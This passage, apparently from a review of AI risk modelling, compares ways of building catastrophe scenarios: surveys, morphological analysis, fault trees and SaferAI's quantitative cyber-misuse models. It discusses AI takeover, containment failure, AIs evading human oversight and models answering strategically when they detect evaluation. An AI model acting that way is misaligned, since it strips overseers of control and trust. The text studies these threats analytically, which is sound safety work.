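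Sixty-nine percent of the respondents had also lowered their estimate for the classic superintelligence scenario since they entered the field. This may mean only that they had come to expect another catastrophe to happen first.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Respondents answered more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, and Clarke, Carlier and Schuett say they would do many things differently if they ran it again. The scenarios overlapped, and the definition of an AI catastrophe included disasters that better AI would have prevented, such as a nuclear war that a well-aligned system could have stopped. At least one respondent was unsure whether to count those.

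Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise with a similar list. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. The largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), instead reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts put the probability of a catastrophe within five years at 18 percent for one caused by concentration of power and about 17 percent for one caused by misaligned AI. But a catastrophe in that study could be a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, far short of a takeover. The concentration of power risk, listed as "power centralization", also includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits. The two figures are therefore weak evidence of which kind of takeover the experts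 expect.

### Losing power without a rogue AI

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described another kind of catastrophe in "Gradual Disempowerment" (January 2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises the risk as coming from interactions between several parts of society, each of which moves away from human influence.

Saeri and colleagues outline an argument of this kind. Ordinary people have power today partly because economies, governments and cultures need their work, thinking and consent. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and citizens can vote. If AI does the work and the thinking, these checks may weaken. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a practical reason to keep its workers healthy, educated and fairly content. If the revenue came from automated companies instead, that reason would be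 much weaker, even if every official meant well.

Christiano's whimper is similar enough that some of its details would fit either account, but Clarke and Martin classed it as outer misalignment, where developers have trained their systems towards the wrong objectives. In the tax example, each AI could do exactly what its owner wants, so better training would not restore the citizens' bargaining power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as an open takeover by a superintelligence, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions build up until society crosses a critical threshold.

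People often delegate decisions without being disempowered. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count handing over authority as an existential catastrophe only if people lose both meaningful influence over the future and every realistic way of regaining it. People who can still overrule or replace the systems have not reached that point. A researcher could apply this test by checking, for example, whether a public agency could still do its work if it switched its AI off.

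Since 2025, researchers have also paid more attention to AI-enabled coups, in which a small group of people uses AI to seize power. Power ends up with those people rather than with the AI systems. Someone planning a coup has always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed, human refusals would matter much less.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a dilemma. A misaligned AGI might take power from everyone, while an aligned one would give whoever controls it unparalleled power. Work that makes AI more obedient could therefore make an AI takeover less likely but a coup easier. Clarke and Martin's definition of takeover excludes coups because it requires AI systems to make the decisions. In the 2020 questionnaire, most coups would have counted as "misuse", along with any other deliberate harm outside a war.

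Many people in the field now want more work on coups. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees where effort should go. Of the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, 43 wanted more resources for preventing takeovers by people using AI, such as to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, mostly because of those who expected AGI later. The question was about priorities, so someone could want more work on coups because few people were doing any. Critics pointed out that the organisers had invited a fairly like-minded group and recommended memos that promoted the topic. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

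### What a list of types can hide

The empty cells in the DeepMind chart helped people look for new threats by showing which combinations nobody had described. But a chart like this can only reveal missing combinations of its own categories. Clarke and Martin's categories all describe AI systems with the wrong goals, so someone could have filled in every combination of speed, number and misalignment without thinking of a coup.

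The way researchers measure harm can also hide threats. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. It kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic damage and used them to define three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does less than about 1.4 billion dollars of damage. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

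These degrees help an official tell a minor incident from a disaster. For example, if an AI coding tool deletes a company's database against instructions, that could count as a loss of control under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It would not count under the *International AI Safety Report*, a multinational scientific assessment, because the company can easily regain control.

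But choosing scenarios by their price skews the set. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction may be overrepresented because it is easy to price. They left out human disempowerment because it was uncertain. The method might have missed it anyway, since people in a story like Christiano's whimper get richer for a while as they lose control. Stix and colleagues also plot each scenario by its severity and by how hard it is to stop, but they use the same economic estimate for both, so the graph can't show a harm that is mild at first and very hard to reverse.

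Other typologies include slow loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes how the *International AI Safety Report* separates active from passive loss of control. Loss of control is active when AI systems evade or oppose human oversight, and passive when people hand important decisions to AI because they trust it or because competition pushes them to. Gradual disempowerment fits the passive category fairly well, but a coup fits neither, since the people behind it keep control of their AI.

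Sienicki and Sienicki separate how a catastrophe starts from how it ends. It can start with misalignment, human misuse, organisational failure or competition, and it can end in extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. This covers more cases because any start can lead to any ending. A coup is still awkward to place, because they define disempowerment as something that happens to humanity, and a coup leaves some humans in power.

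No set of categories will cover every answer, so it helps to leave space for those that don't fit. Martin later read the 2020 survey's "other scenarios" answers and used them in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* to build new types. One was "decay", in which AI makes civilisation more fragile without a single war or takeover. Another was "totalitarianism", which he considered unlikely, though he based his ratings on intuition. The survey answers also described a gradual erosion of values, institutions and human abilities, more than four years before Kulveit and colleagues published "Gradual Disempowerment".

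## Building a set by combining uncertain factors

The DeepMind team found its empty cells by crossing a list of technical causes with a list of paths to catastrophe. Morphological analysis does the same with more lists. An analyst chooses the factors that could shape the future, gives each a few possible values, forms every combination, and then discards those whose values contradict each other. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky, who proposed the general method, called it "totality research".

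The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used the method to build a set of AI scenarios published in July 2025. It also published its factors and its rules for discarding combinations, so outsiders can check how far the method determined the scenarios. A smaller example from Norwegian defence planning shows the steps more simply.

### Four factors and 768 threats to Norway

For a 2007 defence study, a group of experts set out to describe every external threat that Norway might face. Johansen recounts in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* (2018) that they settled on four factors: who acts, with what goal, by what method and with what means. They gave these factors 4, 4, 8 and 6 possible values, for a total of 4 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 768 combinations. The values of each factor had to cover every possibility without overlapping.

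The group checked the 176 possible pairs of values instead of reading through all 768 scenarios. When two values were incompatible, it eliminated every scenario that contained both. Twelve scenarios remained, and the group merged them into six classes, including strategic attack, coercive diplomacy and terrorism.

Judging a single pair impossible can remove many scenarios. The group judged that no state could take military control of all of Norway, because only Russia might have a motive and it lacked the capacity to defeat Norway and its NATO allies. This removed every scenario of complete conquest, as well as every scenario in which an enemy replaces the Norwegian government, which the group assumed would require complete conquest. Johansen recommends repeating such an analysis with different judgements to see what changes.

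In *General Morphological Analysis*, Ritchey (2022) distinguishes three reasons for rejecting a pair of values: they contradict each other, they are very unlikely to occur together in practice, or the analysts prefer to leave the pair out. He warns that analysts should use the last reason with care and label it clearly. Checking pairs typically removes 90 to 99 percent of the combinations.

### Nine yes-or-no questions

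The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors, although its published list contains 22. It chose them for *decision relevance*, meaning that a change in one would alter major decisions, for example by redirecting billions in AI investment or reshaping an international agreement.

The team then cut the list to nine using a filter called *causal independence*. It wanted factors in the middle of the causal chain, each adding something the others didn't. It dropped a public backlash against AI as too far upstream, because it would matter mainly by making an international agreement more likely or by stopping companies from building larger models. It dropped job losses as too far downstream, because they would depend largely on how well AI systems can work alone.

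The team turned each remaining factor into a question with a yes-or-no answer. Three of them show how specific the definitions are:

- **Automated AI R&D:** AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them to do it.
- **Narrow US lead over China:** the leading American developer is less than one year ahead of the leading Chinese developer.
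- **Powerful open-weight models:** the public can obtain the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of at least one model trained with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations.

The other six cover whether AI agents can reliably do ordinary office tasks, whether guardrails prevent large-scale misuse, and whether anyone knows how to align AI systems whose work people can no longer judge. They also cover whether one developer is at least a year ahead of all others, whether the United States and China have both launched huge projects to beat each other, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including those two and the European Union, have a binding agreement to restrict powerful AI.

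These nine factors are not fully independent. For example, the Centre notes that powerful open-weight models would limit how far any developer could pull ahead. But the factors' precise definitions let two readers agree on whether something has happened, which would be difficult with a factor defined only as "openness".

### From 512 combinations to 210

Nine questions with two answers each give 2^9 = 512 combinations. The Centre published four rules for discarding some of them.

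| Combination removed | Reason given |
|---|---|
| No automated AI R&D, and no method for aligning very capable AI | Misalignment is less of a danger when AI is less capable |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, with no international agreement | The two can't both be true unless countries coordinate |
| Powerful open-weight models, and inadequate guardrails | The team wanted to concentrate on cases of misuse |
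| Escalating US–China rivalry, without automated AI R&D | Governments probably wouldn't treat AI as a top security priority |

The number left over is easy to work out, because the rules fall into groups that share no factors:

- Automated R&D, alignment and rivalry have eight combinations. With automated R&D, all four combinations of the other two survive. Without it, only one does, in which alignment is solved and there is no rivalry. That leaves 5.
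- The front-runner, the US lead and the agreement also have eight combinations, and one rule removes one of them. That leaves 7.
- Open-weight models and guardrails have four combinations, and one rule removes one of them. That leaves 3.
- No rule affects useful AI agents, so both answers survive. That leaves 2.

The rules left 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations. They removed 302, or 59 percent, far below the share that Ritchey considers typical. The team then discussed the remaining 210 and used its judgement to reduce them to about ten storylines, removing about 95 percent.

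The rules also raised the share of combinations with automated R&D from half to four fifths (168 of 210), so most of the futures left in the set had fast AI progress. The rule against rivalry without automated R&D contributed to this increase. That rule is open to dispute, because two governments that expect AI to automate research could each spend more than 10 billion dollars on a race years before it does.

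The wording of two rules conflicts with the definitions. The US lead is defined as narrow when it is less than a year, but the explanation of the rule about front-runners describes a narrow lead as at least a year. The rule makes more sense with the definition, because an American company that is a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of China, so the US lead isn't narrow. But the rule also removes a future in which a Chinese company is a year ahead without any agreement, because the leading American developer would be behind, which technically counts as less than a year ahead. The explanation doesn't mention this case.

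The Centre's published rule about open-weight models is the reverse of its explanation. The Centre explains that it left out futures with powerful open-weight models and *no* large-scale misuse because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because those futures were unlikely. Ritchey wants analysts to label this kind of preference, and the Centre did so. But the published rule removes the dangerous futures, in which guardrails are inadequate. The team seems to have followed its explanation rather than the rule, because in one of its published endings a research collective breaks the safeguards on an open-weight model, and hackers then use unrestricted versions in a wave of attacks.

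Correcting either rule changes which combinations remain, but there are still 210. Outsiders can find these mistakes because the Centre published its reasoning, and Johansen counts such an audit trail among the method's main advantages. Readers of AI 2027 have no comparable list of the futures its authors rejected.

### From storylines to ten endings

The team grouped the surviving combinations by large differences between futures first, then by smaller ones. One storyline, an escalating contest between the United States and China, required automated R&D, a narrow American lead and no international agreement. Under the published rules, 24 of the 210 combinations meet those three conditions. The team merged variations into a single story when it judged that the other factors, such as open-weight models, wouldn't change what a policymaker should do.

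The Centre says it had no fixed number of storylines in mind, but it expected about ten and later describes ten as the maximum. The number therefore depends at least as much on how many a policymaker will read as on how many distinct futures there are.

The team wrote each storyline year by year and sent the drafts to 20 experts from universities, civil society and government. It left out people who worked directly for the AI industry. In the first draft, the arms race led to acute conflict, but some reviewers thought a long standoff was also possible, so the published version has an ending for each. Kokotajlo and Lifland of AI 2027 were among the reviewers, so agreement between the two projects is not independent evidence.

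*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each. The Centre chose not to give them probabilities.

| Scenario | What happens | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress stalls and AI settles into narrow uses | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | A few companies control capable AI agents | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail |
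| Diplomacy | A serious AI incident slows development | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete through state-backed projects | Hot War; Multipolar World |
| Take-off | AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control |

Some of the discarded factors came back at this stage. The team had set aside a Chinese move against Taiwan as too far upstream, but *Hot War* includes an invasion of the island. This is reasonable, because a story needs causes and a list of yes-or-no answers doesn't supply any. It also means nobody could derive the ten endings from the nine factors alone.

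Researchers have tried to make this last selection less dependent on taste. Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, argue that scenario sets tend either to stay close to business as usual or to mix cautious and extreme scenarios arbitrarily. They propose choosing the set that is mathematically the most diverse. Diversity could be measured simply by counting the factors on which two scenarios differ, but this would give a change in guardrails the same weight as a change in whether AI can automate research. Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort (2015), in *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques*, designed their method to work even when people disagree about which differences matter. Their method has helped planners choose scenarios for food security, but the Centre relied on discussion instead.

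### The two-axis grid

Many planners avoid hundreds of combinations by using only two factors. They choose the two that seem most important and most uncertain, take two extremes of each, and write a scenario for each of the four resulting combinations. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, note that researchers have called this the "standard" approach to scenario planning, but find that practitioners interpret it in quite different ways.

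Futuribles' *Scenario Building* lists speed and flexibility among the grid's strengths, and suggests using it to test whether a policy would work under a range of conditions. A group can fill in a grid in one meeting and remember it afterwards. The grid also lets them see how two factors interact. Convergence Analysis gives the example of someone who would generally prefer AGI to arrive later, but might prefer it sooner if alignment turned out to be easy. That person would miss this by considering timing and alignment separately. In a study of EU competition law, Hua and Belfield's factors produced 486 combinations, too many to assess one by one. They examined most of the factors separately, which meant they could miss interactions of this kind.

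Using only two axes leaves out every other uncertainty. If the Centre had used two of its nine questions as axes, each box would have contained 128 of the 512 combinations, with seven questions unanswered. Roth and colleagues (2024) report that critics have called scenarios built this way simplistic and reductionist for this reason. Managers can also learn nothing new from the four boxes, as happened with Shell's first attempt.

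The Centre for Future Generations worked with nine factors to develop its five scenarios, but *The future of AI* introduces them using two axes. One is whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and the other is whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop the most advanced systems. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that the axes are not precisely defined and that the scenarios' positions are approximate. The axes work well enough as a guide for readers, but they would have been a poor way to build the set because neither shows whether governments cooperate, which is the main difference between *Diplomacy* and *Arms Race*.

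### Grouping the answers of experts

A team can also rely more on a survey for the sorting. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used 14 factors with three or four values each, which yields 15,116,544 combinations. The values included an AI arms race and a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence within days. They report a total of 47 values, but they list 46 and use 46 to calculate the number of combinations.

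They asked AI researchers, risk analysts and members of AI safety forums to rate each value separately for likelihood and for impact on society and security. They received 79 sets of answers on likelihood but 42 on impact, which many people found harder to judge. Then they paired the values and averaged the two impact scores and the two likelihood scores in each pair. For example, human-level AI had an impact of 0.74 and a likelihood of 0.51, and a competitive race towards advanced AI had an impact of 0.50 and a likelihood of 0.55. The pair scored 0.62 for impact and 0.53 for likelihood.

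This produced 1,120 pairs after Kilian and colleagues removed redundant and inconsistent ones. They sorted the pairs into four groups with similar scores using an algorithm called k-means, which requires the user to choose the number of groups. They matched each value to the group where it scored highest and wrote a story for each group.

The survey includes far more people than the Centre's small team, and it can cover more combinations than anyone could discuss. It can also produce mixtures that an author might not think of. In the scenario *Accelerating Change*, for example, huge technology companies dominate, yet safety standards and international governance are fairly good.

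But two outcomes can have similar scores and still be unlikely to happen together. Respondents gave a likelihood of 0.27 to AI that barely improves and 0.45 to a fast takeoff. The average, 0.36, looks plausible even though the two outcomes contradict each other, so the researchers have to check for contradictions separately.

Sorting by score also tends to put the worst possibilities in one scenario. *Emergence* contains all four values that respondents considered most harmful: a fast takeoff, an arms race, AI that seeks influence, and advanced AI within 20 years. These values may be causally linked, since an arms race could well shorten timelines. A separate analysis of correlations in the ratings also grouped them together. But ratings can correlate simply because some respondents are more pessimistic than others. Convergence Analysis points out that the four scenarios are no better a guide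 to the future than the expert forecasts behind them.

Kilian and colleagues also relied on judgement to choose the factors, the number of groups and the stories. It would be harder for an outsider to trace a questionable scenario back to a particular decision than it would be with the Centre's four rules.

### Where combining factors breaks down

Yes-or-no factors leave out differences of degree. An American lead of two weeks and one of eleven months both count as narrow, although the longer lead would give a company far more time to fix a dangerous model. A threefold and a fiftyfold speedup in research both count as automated R&D, yet much of the plot of AI 2027 depends on that difference. The threshold of 10^27 operations for open-weight models can also miss powerful models, because better algorithms can make a model powerful with less computing.

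Giving each of the nine factors three values instead of two would have raised the number of combinations from 512 to 3^9 = 19,683. The number of pairs to check would have risen only from 144 to 324, so the Centre could probably have checked them all. Grouping the remaining combinations by discussion would have been much harder.

A combination also leaves out the order of events. A binding agreement that comes before automated R&D might prevent a race, while one that comes afterwards might only record its result, but the combination is the same in both cases. Johansen accepts this and describes general scenarios of this kind as static points without cause and effect. *Polyscene* (2026) describes stricter software, which counts a combination as a possible outcome only if it can find a series of steps that leads there within a fixed budget.

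The most serious limitation is that the choice of factors determines what the analysis can find. Koessler and Schuett observe that scenario analysis offers no guidance on choosing and combining factors, so the result depends largely on who takes part. None of the Centre's nine questions concerns who controls AI *within* a country, so a coup by a president and an ordinary election could have the same answers to all nine. Leaving out job losses similarly makes two countries with the same AI look the same, even if one keeps its people in work and the other doesn't. Johansen concedes that analysts can never be sure they have covered every possibility.

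Events can also make scenarios outdated while they are being built. The Centre's project ran from August 2024 to April 2025, and the US presidential election, one of its original factors, was over within three months of the start. The rise of strong open-weight models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek led the team to rewrite an ending of *Take-off* so that more countries and companies took part. Late changes like this one did not go through the structured expert review that had improved the earlier drafts.

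The set has become more dated since. In *Plateau*, progress has levelled off by late 2026 because companies have run short of data and investment, but progress didn't level off. The Centre never said that *Plateau* was likely, so this isn't a failed prediction. But a planner who uses the set now has to move the stall to a later year or drop the slowest of the five futures.

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) proposes using AI models as the experts in a related technique, cross-impact balance analysis. This technique scores how strongly each factor influences the others and keeps the combinations consistent with those scores. The simulated panel gives a reason at each step, and a team can run it again whenever the facts change. This would shorten the eight months considerably, but it would not solve the problem of missing factors if the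 simulated experts had all learned from the same text and overlooked the same things.

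## Tracing the steps from hazard to harm

Safety engineers put events in order and estimate how likely each one is to lead to the next, information that combinations of factors leave out. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of reactor accidents that used two kinds of diagram, the fault tree and the event tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of these diagrams to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. AI researchers have since adapted both kinds of diagram.

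### Fault trees and event trees

A *fault tree* traces a failure, called the top event, back to its causes. It joins conditions with an AND gate if all of them must hold and with an OR gate if any one is enough.

In the invented hospital example, the top event is a week of cancelled operations. It happens only if the gang reaches the patient records undetected and the backups fail. The gang can reach the records if its AI agent exploits a software flaw or if an employee gives away a password. Suppose that in any one attempt the first route works with probability 0.1 and the second, independently, with probability 0.05. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.95) = 0.145. If the backups fail half the time, the probability of the top event is 0.145 × 0.5, or about 0.07.

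The tree helps the hospital decide what to fix. Closing the password route completely would lower the probability from 0.07 to 0.05. Improving the backups so that they fail only one time in ten would lower it to below 0.015, because every path to the top event requires the backups to fail.

An *event tree* works in the opposite direction from a fault tree, starting with one event and branching forward to its possible outcomes. Suppose the agent has found a flaw. In 80 percent of cases, the hospital notices the intruder and loses an afternoon. In the other 20 percent, it notices nothing, and the backups work half the time. So there is a 10 percent chance that staff restore the records within a day and a 10 percent chance that surgeons cancel a week of operations.

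### A fault tree for superintelligence

Neither diagram needs numbers to be useful. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree without any probabilities, because they thought many of the values were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. Their scenario begins with a "seed AI", a system that can improve itself repeatedly until it becomes a superintelligence. For the top event, a major global catastrophe, two things must both happen. The superintelligence must gain enough power to dominate the world, and it must use that power unsafely. Each of these depends on three conditions, and all six must hold:

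- It is possible for self-improvement to produce a superintelligence.
- People build a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

People already disagree about most of these conditions. Some researchers doubt that anyone could ever build an AI that would meet the first condition, and others have suggested that sufficiently intelligent minds become cooperative, which would rule out the fifth. Bostrom argues that nothing could deter a superintelligence with that much power. Anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which condition they think would fail.

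Barrett and Baum also attached possible interventions to the tree. For example, review boards could stop risky projects before anyone builds a seed AI. The tree links the boards separately to each way of building a seed AI, because they might find it easier to stop a large, dedicated project than an AI that emerges from networks already in use.

The gates that connect conditions need as much care as the conditions themselves. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people cannot contain the finished superintelligence, then restate this with *and*. If each failure had an independent probability of 0.5, the probability that containment fails would be 0.75 with *or* and 0.25 with *and*. *And* makes more sense, since a superintelligence can escape only if the limits have already failed to prevent it from existing. Barrett and Baum mark two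 other gates "AND/OR?" because they do not know whether a single failed safety measure would be enough to make an AI's goals unsafe.

The choice of top event also affects which conditions are needed. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that people losing control of their future to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. For a reader who thinks it is, only the first three conditions are needed for a catastrophe.

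### From 560 combinations to nine attacks

SaferAI, the organisation where most of Touzet's co-authors work, has tried to put numbers on diagrams of this kind. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method with six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the *baseline*, the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI.
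4. Choose measurements of AI ability that bear on those factors, such as scores on benchmarks (standard tests).
5. Estimate the *uplift*, which is how far AI at each level of ability would raise each factor.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total harm.

They developed the method on cyberattacks, where AI already adds to the risk and analysts can measure most of the harm in dollars. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used it to build nine risk models in a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

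To choose the scenarios, the researchers described each attack by its actor, target and type, using categories from existing lists. The five levels of actor ranged from hobbyists to the most capable states. The targets came from government lists of critical sectors such as healthcare and energy, and the attack types came from a study of real incidents. The method paper reports 560 combinations, which matches five actor levels, the 16 sectors on the US list and seven attack types (5 × 16 × 7).

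The researchers narrowed these down by favouring attacks that had been common in the past and removing unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They kept only attacks in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, and dropped near-duplicates. They also redefined the attack types, because a category such as phishing (tricking people with fake messages) covers only one stage of an attack. After several rounds of discussion with four cybersecurity experts, they had nine scenarios.

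These rules are looser than the four the Centre for Future Generations published, and an outsider can't work out which combinations each rule removed. Because the researchers followed the rule about expected uplift and picked attacks they thought AI would help with, the share of their scenarios that show uplift is not evidence about cyberattacks in general.

### Calculating a year of harm

Each model extends the calculation from the hospital example by counting the attackers separately:

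*expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success*

As before, the probability of success is the product of the step probabilities. The researchers based the steps on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 general stages, such as gaining entry, moving through a network and causing damage. They left out any stage that an attack could fail at and still succeed overall.

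Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt a four-step attack twice a year. The steps succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, and each successful attack does $2 million of damage. Each of the 200 attempts then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, so on average 6 attacks succeed each year and do $12 million of damage in total.

Now suppose AI raises the probability of each step by a fifth and the number of attempts by half. The probabilities become 0.6, 0.48, 0.36 and 0.6, and their product is about 0.062. With 300 attempts, nearly 19 attacks succeed. The expected harm is about 37 million dollars, about three times the earlier figure, even though no single factor has risen by more than half.

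Analysts can also calculate how much each factor contributed to the increase. The steps together multiplied the harm by 1.2^4, or about 2.07, and the extra attempts multiplied it by 1.5. Murray and colleagues compare the logarithms of such figures, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. By that measure, the steps account for 64 percent of the increase and the attempts for 36 percent. A defender could use this to decide whether to strengthen defenses at a particular step or prepare for more attacks.

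Splitting an attack into more steps makes each one easier to estimate and to match with a test of AI ability. But Murray and colleagues warn that very fine steps leave out routes an expert would have allowed for when answering a broader question. Experts may also have different routes in mind for different steps, so that their combined answers describe an attack nobody would carry out.

### From test scores to probabilities

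Even the baseline is difficult to estimate, because attackers seldom publish their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. The researchers combined police, government and industry figures, mostly from the two or three years before criminals widely adopted AI, and had an expert review each model. To test this kind of review, they planted three false estimates among twelve, and the reviewer objected to all three.

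No record links an AI model's test score to the success of real attacks, so the researchers estimated uplift by asking people to judge the connection. They used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and selected a few from across the range. For each selected task, they asked: if this is the hardest task that an AI can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to that AI to complete this step?

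Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The researchers collect these answers using a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss their reasons, and then estimate again. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine considered one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, in which criminals encrypt and steal data and demand payment. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability.

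This took too long to repeat eight times, so for the other scenarios the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts, including a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked all the simulated answers for implausible values.

Matching a real AI model to the difficulty ranking requires an approximation. The best BountyBench result available to the researchers came from an OpenAI system that found the flaws in five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. They added these ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. The estimates therefore describe a hypothetical AI whose abilities follow the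 difficulty ranking more closely than the real system's do.

The last step is to combine the answers while keeping their uncertainty. For a quantity such as damage, the researchers fit a curve whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the damage from one success could range from 1 to 9 million dollars but is most likely 2 million, the average is (1 + 8 + 9) / 6 = 3 million. In the earlier example, using this average instead of the most likely value would raise the expected harm without AI from 12 to 18 million dollars a year. A computer then draws a value for every factor, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to produce a range of totals. Each time, it draws all the values from one expert's estimates, so that a pessimist's figures stay together.

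### Results of the nine cyber models

The researchers compared the baseline with the best AI available in October 2025.

| Attacker | Attack | Estimated yearly harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Invoice fraud by email | Rises most |
| Very small criminal group | Data theft and extortion | Rises |
| Very small criminal group | Stealing logins to sell | Rises |
| Criminal syndicate | Overloading a company's online services | Rises |
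| Criminal syndicate | Ransomware, smaller company | Rises |
| Criminal syndicate | Ransomware, large company | Falls |
| Leading cyber institution | Sabotage of a regional electricity supplier | Rises |
| Leading cyber institution | Sabotage of a major electricity supplier | Rises |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons maker | Falls |

The estimated harm was higher still for an AI that could solve even the hardest tasks selected from both benchmarks. AI models have improved greatly since October 2025, so those higher estimates may now be the more relevant ones.

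AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single factor explained most of the uplift across the nine models. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts reasoned that attacking more often raises the risk of detection and requires more infrastructure. The researchers also paired small and large targets to see whether AI would let the same attackers take on larger ones. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed signs for electricity suppliers.

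The two falls are partly an artefact. The simulated experts said that AI of that generation could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but they also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Suppose the baseline damage ranges from $1 million to $9 million with a peak at $2 million, and a simulated expert keeps the peak but gives a range of $1 million to $3 million. The average drops from $3 million to $2 million, so AI appears to have reduced the harm by a third even though the best guess is unchanged.

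The simulated experts probably also understated the uplift elsewhere. On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compound because the quantities are multiplied together, so if three of them are each half as large, the total is an eighth as large. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

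The human answers are not a reliable standard either. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Asking an AI model how dangerous AI models are is also somewhat circular. Jackson and colleagues worry that as models become more capable and more aware of when people are evaluating them, their answers may become biased or even strategic.

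The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, as if no safeguard worked, and leave out any new defences. Both choices raise the estimates, but the models' poor handling of rare, enormous losses probably lowers them. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They published the numbers so that critics could say which ones they disagree with, and have suggested ways to test them against later evidence.

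### When steps succeed or fail together

Suppose an attack has four steps and each succeeds half the time. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds with probability 0.5^4, or about 0.06. If they always succeed or fail together, the probability is 0.5, and the expected harm is eight times as high, even though each step's success rate is the same.

AI makes it more realistic to treat the steps as dependent on one another, because a model's abilities tend to improve together. Jackson and colleagues give the example that a model good at creating malicious software is likely to be good at avoiding detection too. They write that most current risk models assume the steps are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified.

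Real cases will usually fall between these extremes. Suppose a gang's AI is equally likely to be strong or weak, and nobody knows which. A strong AI completes each of the four steps with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.2, so each step still succeeds half the time on average. The whole attack succeeds with probability 0.8^4 ≈ 0.41 if the AI is strong and 0.2^4 = 0.0016 if it is weak, for an average of about 0.21. Multiplying the average probabilities of the four steps would again give only 0.06.

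Conditional probabilities, as in the hospital example, give the right answer. The first step succeeds with probability 0.5. An attacker who has completed it probably has the strong AI, so the probability for the second step is 0.68. By the same reasoning, the third and fourth are about 0.76 and 0.79. Multiplying the four gives 0.21.

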